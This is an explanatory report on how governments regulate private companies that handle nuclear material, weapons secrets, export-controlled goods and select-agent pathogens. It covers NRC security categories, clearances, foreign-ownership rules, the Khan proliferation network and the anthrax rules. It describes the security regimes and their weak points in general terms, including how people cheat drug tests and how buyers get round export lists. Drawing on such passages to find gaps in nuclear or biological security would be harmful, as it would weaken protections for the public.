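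Inspectors sometimes get information that the public does not. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the Nuclear Fuel Services plant in Erwin, Tennessee, and could have started a chain reaction that killed workers nearby. The plant makes fuel for the Navy, and the NRC was withholding documents about the plant from the public at the time. People living nearby learned of the leak more than a year later.

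### How the duties grow with the quantity

Record-keeping and reporting begin at one gram of uranium-235, uranium-233 or plutonium, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Above that, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts holdings into three categories by how useful they would be to someone making a bomb. The strictest, Category I, begins at what the rules call a formula quantity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Formula quantity* defines it as 5,000 grams or more, computed as follows:

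grams = (grams of uranium-235) + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only if it is in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more. The multiplier of 2.5 is there because a bomb needs less plutonium or uranium-233 than uranium-235.

Category I starts at 5,000 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 2,000 grams of plutonium. A company with 2,000 grams of such uranium-235 and 1,500 grams of plutonium is below both limits, but the formula for combined holdings counts each gram of plutonium as 2.5 grams. The total is 2,000 + 2.5 × 1,500 = 5,750 grams, which puts the company in Category I. Without the formula, a company could stay below each limit while collecting enough of both materials to be dangerous.

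| Category | Holdings that reach it, in simplified form | Example | Full count of the material | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | Large amounts of uranium enriched to less than 10 percent, or small amounts of richer material | GLE's planned plant | At least about once a year | Detect intruders and call for help |
| II | 10 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, or over 1 kg in richer uranium, or over 500 g of plutonium | TRISO-X | At least every nine months | The same, with staff screening and tighter access |
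| I | 5,000 g by the formula | The Navy's fuel plants | At least every six months | An armed force that can defeat a specified attack |

Only two private sites in the United States are licensed for Category I material. Both belong to BWXT, the company that leads the contractor at Pantex, and make fuel for the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. Double fences with alarms surround the sites, and guards with military-style weapons protect them day and night. Nobody may work alone with the material, and employees pass through detectors on the way out. Between full counts, the accounting system must be able to detect a loss of five formula kilograms within days.

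The NRC also specifies the attack, known as the design basis threat, that a Category I site must be able to defeat. The attackers are well trained, willing to die, and armed with automatic weapons and explosives. They come in one or more teams and have help from an insider, but their number is secret. The site must also plan for vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The NRC stages mock assaults to test the guards. A Category III plant does not have to be able to fight off attackers, because a thief would need to take tonnes of its uranium and then enrich it much further to make a bomb.

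The weakest point in this scheme may be the 20 percent line. Many new reactors need uranium enriched to just below that level, called high-assay low-enriched uranium. A company can hold tonnes of this fuel and stay in Category II because the fuel doesn't count toward the formula. In 2024 a group of scientists including Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, argued in the journal *Science* that several hundred kilograms of it might be enough for a crude weapon. If they are right, the formula works well for the small stocks of highly enriched material it was designed for, but poorly for the fuel that companies now want to make in bulk.

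### International inspectors in a private plant

The NRC's security rules mainly protect against theft and terrorism. The IAEA checks whether governments are diverting nuclear material from civil use, which requires inspecting the records and facilities of private firms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require these inspections in the United States, which it recognises as a nuclear-weapon state. The US government nevertheless offered its civil plants for inspection, under an agreement that took effect in 1980, after countries such as West Germany and Japan complained that inspections would otherwise burden their companies but not American competitors.

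The US government gives the IAEA a list of eligible plants, and the IAEA picks the ones it wants to inspect. NRC rules then require the company to describe the plant's design, report its stocks and transfers in a standard form, and admit the inspectors. The inspectors check the company's records against the material, weigh cylinders of uranium, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The IAEA selects few American plants because its budget is limited and the United States is already known to have nuclear weapons, so discovering a secret one would reveal little.

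Companies in countries without nuclear weapons must admit international inspectors. Urenco's plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, for example, are open to inspectors from both the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority. Under an arrangement from the 1980s, inspectors can demand access to the centrifuge halls at very short notice. They follow agreed routes that let them check the pipework for signs of weapons-grade production without learning how the centrifuges work, so the company keeps its most valuable technical secrets.

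### The loosening of 2025 and 2026

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months. The order also directed the NRC to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026).

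The order attacked two principles behind the radiation rules. One is that any dose, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. The other is that companies should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limit. In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, a new set of licensing rules for reactors, and left out the second principle, saying that its general radiation standards were sufficient. Those standards still contained the principle at the time, so the immediate effect was small, but *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, says the omission might signal the NRC's wider approach.

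In October the NRC changed its rules so that contested hearings will have to finish within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on how complicated the application is. Hearings will begin soon after the judges accept an objection, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) quotes the NRC's general counsel as saying that the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent", meaning the step that holds up the process. Starting hearings earlier will probably make it harder for objectors to argue their case, because they may have to argue about safety before they can read the staff's conclusions.

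Another of the May 2025 orders lets some companies avoid the NRC at first. The Energy and Defense Departments can authorise reactors on federal land under their own powers, without a direct role for the NRC, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. *NRIC Adds 13 Projects to Nuclear Energy Launch Pad* (Patel, 2026) reports that the Energy Department added 13 projects to a programme for new reactors and fuel plants in August 2026. A company still needs an NRC licence to sell the same design commercially. Under a rule that the NRC finalised in October, it will be able to reuse the test data and analyses from its government-approved reactor, but will have to identify where the commercial plant differs.

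The Energy Department now has much the same conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. It funds the new reactors, wants them built quickly and decides whether the first ones are safe enough to run.

### Does licensing make nuclear power expensive?

Supporters of the changes blame regulation for the industry's decline. According to the order, the government authorised 133 civil reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two of those approved since have entered service. The order also claimed that the NRC's hourly fees rewarded slow work. Joe Dominguez, head of Constellation, the largest American nuclear plant operator, complained about time lost on permits and on "answering silly questions, not the important ones".

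Some recent cases support them. TRISO-X applied in April 2022 and waited almost four years for its licence, while GLE waited 16 months. A start-up has to pay engineers and investors while it waits, so the delay costs it much more than the NRC's fee. Some of the time spent on the slower reviews probably did not improve safety.

But the larger costs mostly come after licensing. The two newest American reactors, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, were licensed in 2012, about four years after the application. Construction took more than eleven years, and the cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. Builders had started with an unfinished design, suppliers delivered faulty parts, and Westinghouse, the main contractor, went bankrupt. GLE's history also shows how little a licence can matter, since the company had one for eight years and did not build.

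Rules can raise construction costs in other ways, for example if a regulator demands changes to a half-built plant, as often happened after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In a 2020 study of American construction costs in *Joule*, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed roughly a third of the increase they examined to safety requirements, and much of the rest to problems such as falling productivity on building sites. Regulation is therefore a substantial part of the cost but probably not most of it, and faster paperwork alone won't make reactors cheap. Looser safety standards might save more, but the public would then bear some of the risk.

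Critics worry about who will review the applications. The NRC is losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House wants to cut nearly 200 more jobs. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* lists the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Oregon Department of Energy among the sceptics of the new rule on test data. Some commenters feared that the data might be classified, which would keep outsiders from examining it. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently and that its safety standards had not changed. None of the new plants licensed under the faster schedules is running yet, so it is too early to tell whether the staff missed anything.

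### Plutonium for start-ups

The government has also offered companies plutonium from its weapons programme. In October 2025 the Energy Department invited applications for up to 19 tonnes, according to Wilkins (2025), in *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman*. The title refers to Oklo, a reactor company that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has backed and used to chair. In May 2026 the department chose Oklo, Exodys Energy, SHINE, Standard Nuclear and Flibe Energy for advanced negotiations. Nilsen (2026) reported in *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium* that the companies had no final agreement at that point.

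American plants cannot yet make enough of the more enriched uranium that many new reactors require. Oklo's chief executive, Jacob DeWitte, says plutonium could serve as fuel until they can. Using it would also rid the government of a material that is expensive to guard and that it had planned to dilute and bury in New Mexico. The government's last attempt to turn surplus plutonium into reactor fuel ended in 2018, when the first Trump administration abandoned a half-built factory in South Carolina after the programme's expected cost had reached nearly $50 billion.

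Three Democratic members of Congress warned that the transfer would make it easier for terrorists or hostile states to get a nuclear bomb, and that the United States could hardly tell other countries to avoid civil plutonium while using it at home. The second objection is harder to answer, because better physical security can reduce the risk of theft but would not stop a government that wants a plutonium stockpile from citing American civil use as a peaceful justification.

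The IAEA uses a working figure of eight kilograms per bomb, so the 19 tonnes would be enough for more than 2,000 bombs. Under the NRC's rules, a start-up with two kilograms would be in Category I, the same category as two plants that have handled weapons-grade uranium for the Navy for decades.

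## Who may work for the firm, own it, learn its secrets or buy from it?

A start-up that took plutonium from the American weapons programme would need guards and fences, but these would not stop an employee with a valid pass or a customer who had paid for a machine. So officials would also investigate its engineers, ask who owned its shares, control what it could publish and decide which foreigners it could help.

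### Clearances and the Human Reliability Program

The Department of Energy and the NRC grant two main security clearances, Q and L. A Q clearance allows access to nuclear weapons information up to Top Secret. An L clearance allows access to ordinary Secret documents, but only to the lowest grade of weapons information. The employer requests the clearance, and government investigators then check the applicant's finances, criminal record, drug use and foreign contacts. For a Q clearance, they also interview people who know the applicant. A clearance holder may see a document only if the job requires it.

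The Energy Department runs a Human Reliability Program for the most dangerous jobs, in addition to requiring a Q clearance, because someone with a clean record can still be drunk or suicidal at work. It created the program in 2004 by merging two earlier schemes, according to a notice on GovInfo. The program covers people who work with nuclear explosives and those who guard, transport or have access to Category I quantities of nuclear material. It also covers anyone who knows the weak points in the protection of a weapons convoy. The same rules apply to contractors' staff and civil servants.

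Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, each of these workers must pass four checks a year. A supervisor reviews their behaviour, a doctor and a psychologist assess their health, a manager weighs the results together with random drug and alcohol tests, and a security specialist re-examines their file. Anyone who has taken a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible. People who handle nuclear explosives may not drink alcohol in the eight hours before a scheduled shift. After five consecutive days of sick leave, workers must see the site's medical staff before returning to normal duties. Workers must also report any condition that needs medication and any worrying behaviour they notice in a colleague.

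A supervisor who reasonably doubts that a worker is reliable must take them off these duties at once, keep them away from the material and tell management within 24 hours. This temporary removal is not in itself a reason to stop their pay. If the site's senior federal manager then revokes the certification, the worker has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration or for a hearing before an administrative judge. At the hearing, the worker must show that the decision was clearly wrong or that extraordinary circumstances justify reversing it. The judge ignores evidence that the worker has reformed since the decision and resolves doubts in favour of security.

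These rules would be very harsh in most jobs, but they make sense for people who assemble warheads. Their main weakness is that they depend on workers reporting their own problems. Someone with depression who expects to lose an interesting job may avoid the doctor, so a strict rule can lead workers to hide the most useful information. Paying workers during temporary removal helps, though probably not completely.

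The programme's legal basis has also become less secure. *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a Department of Energy rule due to take effect in July of that year, attaches expiry dates to many of the department's regulations. Most would lapse after one year unless the department extended them. The Human Reliability Program and the rules on protecting nuclear secrets got five years, because the Secretary of Energy judged that they protect people, material and information. The department can renew them as often as it likes, but without renewal they would lapse in 2031.

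### Drug tests at commercial reactors

At a commercial reactor, the company decides who gets in, following steps prescribed by NRC rules. It checks the applicant's identity, employment, credit and references, sends fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal record check, and arranges a psychological assessment. An ordinary reactor worker needs no government clearance. NRC rules also limit working hours, normally to 16 in any 24-hour period, because exhaustion can make an operator as dangerous as drunkenness can.

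The companies must also test workers for drugs and alcohol. In 2025 they reported that 1,174 workers had failed, the highest total in five years, and that a record 293 had tried to cheat, according to slides from NRC officials cited in *Nuclear Plants Reported More Than 1,100 Drug or Alcohol Testing Violations* (Moltzen, 2026). The industry runs well over 100,000 tests a year, so the failure rate is low. The most common way to cheat is to submit someone else's urine or a synthetic substitute.

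One of those who failed a drug test was a licensed operator at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. He gave a sample for a random test on 17 July 2025 and worked at the reactor two days later, before the laboratory had reported the result. The result, on 28 July, showed cocaine well above the federal limit. No supervisor had noticed anything. He failed another test two months later, when he was trying to regain access to the plant.

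In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed cutting the annual rate of random drug and alcohol testing from 50 percent to 25 percent for most employees of the power companies. The rate would stay at 50 percent for reactor operators, guards, contractors and certain supervisors. Contractors fail the tests two to three times as often as the companies' own staff.

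A rate of 50 percent does not mean that half the workers take a test each year, because names go back into the pool and some come up twice. If each draw is random and independent, the number of tests per worker roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of escaping for a whole year is:

- at a rate of 50 percent, e^(−0.5), or about 61 percent
- at a rate of 25 percent, e^(−0.25), or about 78 percent

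Everyone in the Human Reliability Program takes at least one random test every 12 months. Moltzen reports that the NRC's change would remove about 12,600 tests a year. This implies that the change would affect roughly 50,000 people.

The NRC bases its case on some 35 years of low failure rates among these employees. But the testing rate was 50 percent in those years, and some employees may have stayed sober because of it, so the figures can't show what would happen at 25 percent. New York State similarly complained that the NRC had offered no substantive analysis for the cut, and the electricians' union also criticised the changes.

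Another part of the proposal would probably improve testing. It would let companies use saliva instead of urine for every kind of test, and cheating would be much harder because staff can watch a person give saliva. The NRC says cheating accounts for 25 to 30 percent of drug violations in a typical year, so this change could matter more than the number of tests.

The NRC is also reducing its checks on the companies. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) lists eight of the eleven security inspection procedures for retirement, including those for staff access and fitness for duty. Two broader procedures will keep the parts the NRC considers most important for risk.

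### What vetting missed at the Navy Yard

On 16 September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a computer technician, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. He worked for a private subcontractor, The Experts, and had a Secret clearance and a valid pass.

The Navy had cleared him in 2008, when he was a sailor. He did not disclose that police in Seattle had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out the tyres of a stranger's car. The background report sent to the Navy said that he had deflated the tyres and did not mention the gun. Under the rules of the time, nobody had to investigate him again for ten years.

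Six weeks before the attack, Alexis told police in Rhode Island that people were following him and using a microwave machine to send vibrations into his body. His employer withdrew his access, restored it two days later and did not tell the Navy. The Pentagon's review found that he would have lost his access if the company had reported what it knew. Managers thought the information was too uncertain to pass on, and may also have worried about treating him unfairly.

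The reviews recommended continuous evaluation, in which computers regularly search police, court and financial records for people who already hold clearances. The government has since adopted it widely. These searches would give the government a better chance of learning about an arrest like the one in Seattle if it happened after the clearance was granted, but they do not help much when the only warning is a phone call between two managers. Government checks on workers who handle dangerous pathogens have the same difficulty detecting problems that develop after the first investigation.

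### Foreign owners and the managers they appoint

A company cannot do classified work for the American government until the government has cleared the company itself. The clearance process includes a test for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), set out in the industrial security rules at 32 CFR part 117. A company fails the test if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has used it, to affect the company's management in a way that could expose classified information or harm its performance of classified contracts.

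The firm has to fill in a form about its shareholders, directors, debts and income. For example, it must say whether any foreigner owns 5 percent or more of its shares, and whether one foreign source supplied 5 percent or more of its revenue. A firm with only American shareholders can still have a problem if it depends on a foreign lender or customer.

A company with a foreign investor can still do classified work. The government usually asks for one of the following arrangements, depending on how much power the investor has over the company. The examples of ownership come from *Mitigation Agreements*, by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that supervises most cleared companies.

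| Foreign stake | Arrangement | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Minority, with no right to a board seat, such as a British citizen with 10 percent | Board resolution | The board formally shuts the owner out of classified matters |
| Minority, with a right to a board seat, such as a Danish company with 25 percent | Security control agreement | The owner's director stays, and independent American directors join the board |
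| Majority or effective control | Special security agreement | The independent directors outnumber the owner's, and access to the most sensitive secrets may need special approval |
| Majority or effective control | Proxy agreement | Cleared American citizens vote the owner's shares |
| Majority or effective control | Voting trust | American trustees take legal title to the shares |

Under a security control agreement, as the Department of Energy defines it, the foreign owner still has a say in the business through its director, but that director cannot see classified information. To deal with influence that does not come from shares, a firm may give an independent director specific oversight duties or set up a special committee of executives, according to the eCFR.

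A proxy agreement gives the strongest protection short of a sale, but the parent company keeps only the profits and loses nearly all say in how the subsidiary earns them. Many foreign owners prefer a special security agreement for this reason, including Britain's BAE Systems, whose American subsidiary is a large supplier to the Pentagon. *How FOCI Boards Work*, by the compliance company ISI Defense, points to friction on such boards, because the independent directors owe duties to both the company and the government. A director who blocks a useful visit by the parent's engineers may be serving the duty to the government at the expense of the duty to the company.

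The firm's most senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of insider threats must also hold clearances as high as the firm's own. Only American citizens can get a clearance. Other directors may go without one if the board formally excludes them from classified matters. Under proxy agreements and voting trusts, managers in posts that need a clearance must also live in the United States, according to *FOCI Mitigation Instruments* from DSS, the Pentagon agency's predecessor.

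These rules apply only to companies that want classified work. A firm that holds no government secrets can usually take foreign money without a FOCI review, though a separate government committee may block or unwind foreign investments that threaten national security. GLE has Australian and Canadian owners and works with classified technology, so it has to satisfy the FOCI rules at its American plant.

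### The old ban on foreign reactor owners

Until 2026, foreigners could own a uranium enrichment plant in the United States but not a power reactor, which is odd because a centrifuge plant can much more easily be used to make material for a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 prohibited the NRC from licensing a reactor to any company it knew or had reason to believe was under foreign ownership, control or domination. Congress had put enrichment plants under separate licensing rules, which allowed Urenco to own one in New Mexico.

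The ban stopped the French company EDF from building a new reactor at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland. EDF had planned the reactor with an American partner, and when the partner left, EDF was the only applicant, as K&L Gates recounts. France was a nuclear-armed ally with more experience of building reactors than almost any other country, so it is hard to see what danger the ban averted.

Congress relaxed the ban in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Exceptions From Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (2026) lists 37 countries whose governments, companies and citizens may own American reactors. They are India and all members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) except Turkey. Turkey is excluded because its defence procurement agency was under American sanctions when the Act passed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) confirmed that the change would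 take effect on 7 July.

The NRC must still find, in each case, that the licence would not harm defence, security or public health, and it will keep checking sanctions lists. The old ban remains for owners from other countries, and for what the law calls production facilities, chiefly reactors built to make plutonium and plants that separate it from used fuel. The new approach seems better because the NRC considers whether a particular owner is dangerous. However, it relies more on officials' judgement, so an investor from a friendly country can't be certain of approval in advance.

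### Information that is secret from birth

Most classified information in the United States is secret because an official decided to classify it, and officials can normally classify only information that the government owns, produced or controls. Restricted Data, which people call "born secret", is classified without such a decision. The Atomic Energy Act defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it.

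Congress first adopted this approach in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb but physicists elsewhere could plausibly work out how to make one. If a discovery had become secret only once an official classified it, the discoverer could have published it first. The definition is very broad, but the government has since declassified most of what a civil reactor company needs. Britain has no general equivalent, although 2004 regulations make it a crime to disclose uranium enrichment technology in ways that could help someone build a weapon.

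The best-known test came in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article about the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no clearance and little scientific training, had worked out the design from encyclopedias, published articles, visits to weapons plants and conversations with people who worked on such weapons. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

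In *United States v. Progressive*, the government argued that the article was Restricted Data even if every fact in it came from public sources, because Morland had put the facts together. The magazine replied that the First Amendment protected the article and that information a journalist could find in a library was hardly secret. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to a hydrogen bomb, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might lead to nuclear war, while wrongly forbidding it would only restrict the magazine's freedom to publish. He forbade publication in March.

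The case ended before a higher court could rule. A researcher for the defence found that Los Alamos had put sensitive reports about hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of its library. In September, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that set out much the same ideas as Morland's article. The government dropped the case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November.

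No appeal court has decided whether the government may treat a private citizen's own ideas as secret from birth. Warren's reasoning has some force, because wrongly allowing publication could have done far more harm than wrongly stopping it. But the same argument would justify stopping almost any publication if officials described the danger vividly enough. The trial also drew far more attention to the subject than an article in a small magazine would have.

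### SILEX and the patents nobody can have

The government has also used this power on a private company's technology. In the 1990s Silex Systems developed its laser enrichment process in Australia. It then made a deal with an American enrichment company, and the two governments signed a treaty so the work could move to the United States. In June 2001 the Energy Department declared certain information about the process Restricted Data, the first time it had classified information generated by private parties.

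The company kept its invention and later licensed it to the business that became GLE. But engineers need clearances to work on the sensitive parts, a partner has to pass the ownership checks, and nobody can publish the full process. Secrecy has one commercial advantage, since a rival who steals the design faces prison as well as a lawsuit.

Many physicists thought the greater risk was the plant itself. A laser enrichment plant could be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less power, which would make a secret one harder to find. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the NRC to require every application for an enrichment licence to include an assessment of proliferation risk. It argued that a successful American plant would show other countries that the method was worth pursuing. The NRC refused in 2013 because it considered its existing rules sufficient. Those rules protect the details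 of the method well, but they can't hide that a company has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in it.

The Atomic Energy Act also forbids patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. A patent normally gives an inventor a monopoly in exchange for publishing the invention, and here the government wants neither. The inventor can instead ask the government for compensation or an award. For other sensitive inventions, including non-nuclear ones, the Patent Office can issue a secrecy order, which delays the patent and bans disclosure. About 6,000 such orders have been in force in recent years.

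### Who may buy

American arms makers must register with the State Department, even if they never export anything. The fee has been at least $3,000 a year since 2025. Registration gives the department a list of who makes weapons and who runs those companies, but does not itself authorise any sales. A company normally needs a licence for each export, and must give the department 60 days' notice before selling itself to a foreign buyer.

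For dual-use goods, the exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Department's control list, then checks the destination, the customer and the intended use. A vacuum pump may need a licence for export to Pakistan but not to Canada. A buyer can get around the list by asking for something slightly below the listed specification, so catch-all rules require a licence even for an unlisted item if the seller knows that it will go into a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or certain missiles.

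"Knows" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the rule by not asking. The Commerce Department publishes warning signs, such as a customer who declines installation and training for a complicated machine, or who gives a freight company as the final address. It can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence, as it has done with advanced AI chips. The EU also has catch-all rules for dual-use goods. Large companies employ specialists to run these checks, while a small machine shop may rely on one busy sales manager who has an incentive to believe the customer.

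The Energy Department regulates nuclear know-how under a separate set of rules, 10 CFR part 810. The law forbids Americans to help produce special nuclear material abroad, directly or indirectly, without the Secretary of Energy's authorisation. A general authorisation covers ordinary reactor work for most allies, but a company must apply for specific permission for China, Russia and many other countries. Approval has often taken a year or more.

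Part 810 applies to conversations, so an engineer in Pittsburgh who explains an unpublished reactor design to a Chinese colleague in the same office is treated as having sent the technology to China, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. The rule makes an exception for foreigners who work at an NRC-licensed plant, if they have passed the plant's access checks and signed a confidentiality agreement. It also exempts public information, such as a textbook explanation of how reactors work.

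The rule applies even to help for countries with established nuclear programs. Allen Ho, an American nuclear engineer, recruited and paid American experts to advise China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company, on making reactor components. China already had nuclear weapons and dozens of reactors in operation or under construction, but Ho pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiring to produce special nuclear material abroad without permission, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

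### The Khan network

The most damaging failure of these controls began in 1972, when FDO, a Dutch engineering firm and Urenco subcontractor, hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan had only a low-level clearance, but FDO let him translate documents on Urenco's newest centrifuges and visit the plant at Almelo. Frits Veerman, a photographer who shared his office, noticed secret drawings at Khan's home and warned their managers, who were unwilling to listen. At the end of 1975 Khan returned to Pakistan with centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts.

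He then bought from those companies. One Dutch firm sold Pakistan about 6,500 tubes of specially hardened steel against its government's advice. It could do so because the unfinished tubes were not on the export control list. A British subsidiary of Emerson Electric supplied devices that regulate the speed of centrifuge motors. Officials extended the controls after journalists and a member of Parliament drew attention to the purchases, but Pakistan had already received some of the goods.

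From the late 1980s Khan and his partners also sold the technology, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya ordered a complete enrichment plant and also received a bomb design. The network consisted largely of private businesses. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan trader, organised deals from Dubai. Swiss, German and British engineers found suppliers, and a workshop in South Africa built the pipework for the Libyan plant.

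Scomi Precision Engineering, a Malaysian factory, made many of the centrifuge parts under the supervision of a Swiss engineer, Urs Tinner. It sent 14 kinds of aluminium component to Dubai, and the company said it believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Its owners may have been telling the truth, since someone who has never seen a centrifuge is unlikely to recognise a single part of one. Malaysia had no general law on strategic exports at the time, so the factory did not need an export licence.

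In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a German ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where investigators found thousands of centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory, bound for Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

The suppliers' punishments were not much heavier. A German court sentenced Gotthard Lerch, one of the engineers, to five and a half years in prison, most of which he had already served. Two men in South Africa received suspended prison sentences. Tinner, his father and his brother avoided further time in prison through a deal with Swiss prosecutors, whose case was weaker because the Swiss government had shredded much of the evidence. The Tinners had worked with the CIA. Governments may learn a lot about a network by using suppliers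 as informants, but doing so also makes it hard to punish anyone.

Better lists alone would not have stopped Khan's network. It divided the work among countries so that no supplier had to export an obvious weapon, and it sent goods through places where officials did not check them. A careful exporter in Germany would have lost the order to a less careful one, or to a workshop in a country with no rules.

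### Resolution 1540

In April 2004 the UN Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit private groups and individuals from making, acquiring, possessing or trading nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also account for and guard the relevant materials, police their borders, and control exports, transit, brokering and finance. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted in favour after insisting that the resolution should not apply retroactively.

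This was unusual because the Council imposed these duties on all UN members at once, including those that had refused to sign arms control treaties. Some governments complained that 15 countries were writing laws for everyone else. The alternative, a new treaty, would have taken years, and the countries most useful to smugglers might not have joined it.

The United Arab Emirates adopted a strategic trade law in 2007, and Malaysia passed one in 2010. Many poorer countries moved more slowly because they had few nuclear goods and more urgent uses for trained customs officers. The Security Council's committee on Resolution 1540 collects national reports and arranges help, but it has no inspectors, and the resolution sets no automatic penalty for a state that does nothing. A government can therefore pass a good law and report it to the committee without ever prosecuting a company.

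## How are biotechnology and chemical companies bound?

Private drug companies, vaccine makers and chemical manufacturers handle deadly materials. They own their plants and products, and most of their work needs no special permission. The United States concentrates on roughly 60 pathogens and toxins, and checks every company that holds more than a small exempt amount of any of them. In nearly every country, chemical companies must declare certain substances and admit international inspectors. Both systems rely on lists, so they protect less well against unlisted dangers.

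### Who may keep anthrax

In 1995 the American Type Culture Collection, a private supplier of microbes, sent three vials of plague bacteria to Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio laboratory worker with links to white supremacists who had ordered them. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors could only charge him with fraud over how he had placed the order. Congress restricted shipments of dangerous microbes in 1996 and extended the rules to possession in 2002, after anthrax letters had killed five people.

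The law calls the listed pathogens and toxins select agents. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Agriculture Department's inspection service run the programme. eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* bars a company from possessing, using or transferring a select agent without a certificate of registration. The company must appoint a Responsible Official, and before it is registered it may have to submit its security and emergency plans or pass an inspection. The certificate covers one site, named agents and named activities, and lasts three years at most. Any change needs approval beforehand.

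The select agent rules deal more with access to the agents than with influence over the company. The FBI conducts a security risk assessment of the company, the Responsible Official, the managers in charge of the agents and anyone who owns at least half of the business. An investor with 49 percent and no management role can therefore avoid the check, whereas a company that wants classified work must disclose foreign stakes of 5 percent or more.

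Every worker who could get hold of an agent needs an assessment too. The statute on GovInfo excludes people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug users, anyone ever committed to a mental institution and people dishonourably discharged from the armed forces. It also excludes citizens of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* lets officials refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years, and rejected applicants can appeal.

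A records check cannot detect problems that were never recorded. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked for years at the US Army's biodefence laboratory and had a history of serious psychiatric problems. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. Since 2013, employers have had to assess whether staff are suitable to work with the most dangerous agents, and to keep monitoring them afterwards.

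*Select Agents and Toxins* (eCFR) allows inspectors to arrive without notice. The Federal Select Agent Program reported 230 registered organisations in 2024, about 39 of them commercial companies, and 196 inspections. That year, 8,902 people had active assessments, and the programme denied access to 18. Laboratories reported 273 releases, none of which made anyone ill, and nine losses, eight of which turned out to be record-keeping errors. They reported no thefts. In 2025, government funding lapsed for 43 days, but the programme still issued 164 final inspection reports that year, 88 percent of them within 30 business days (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026).

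The programme suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024. That may be because laboratories are well run, but the regulator's figures depend heavily on what laboratories choose to report. Texas A&M University failed to report a worker's 2006 brucellosis infection, and the CDC learned of it only after an outside campaigner obtained the university's records. The CDC halted the university's select agent work for months, and the university paid $1 million.

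The maximum civil fine is now $435,272 for an individual and $870,549 for a company, according to the eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*. Possession without registration is punishable by up to five years in prison, or ten for someone in an excluded group.

Smallpox is the exception, because the law treats it almost exactly like an atomic bomb. Nobody may make or possess the virus except under the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The minimum prison sentence and the maximum fine are the same as for a private nuclear weapon. Congress defined the virus to include derivatives that share more than 85 percent of its gene sequence, so a company can't escape the ban by altering the virus slightly.

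### Rules that follow the money

The select agent rules apply no matter who pays for the work. They also restrict a few experiments. Under eCFR's *Restricted experiments*, nobody may deliberately give a select agent certain kinds of drug resistance without federal approval. But no general federal law stops a company from making an unlisted microbe more dangerous. The government has mostly dealt with risky experiments by attaching conditions to research grants, and a start-up funded by venture capital has not accepted those conditions.

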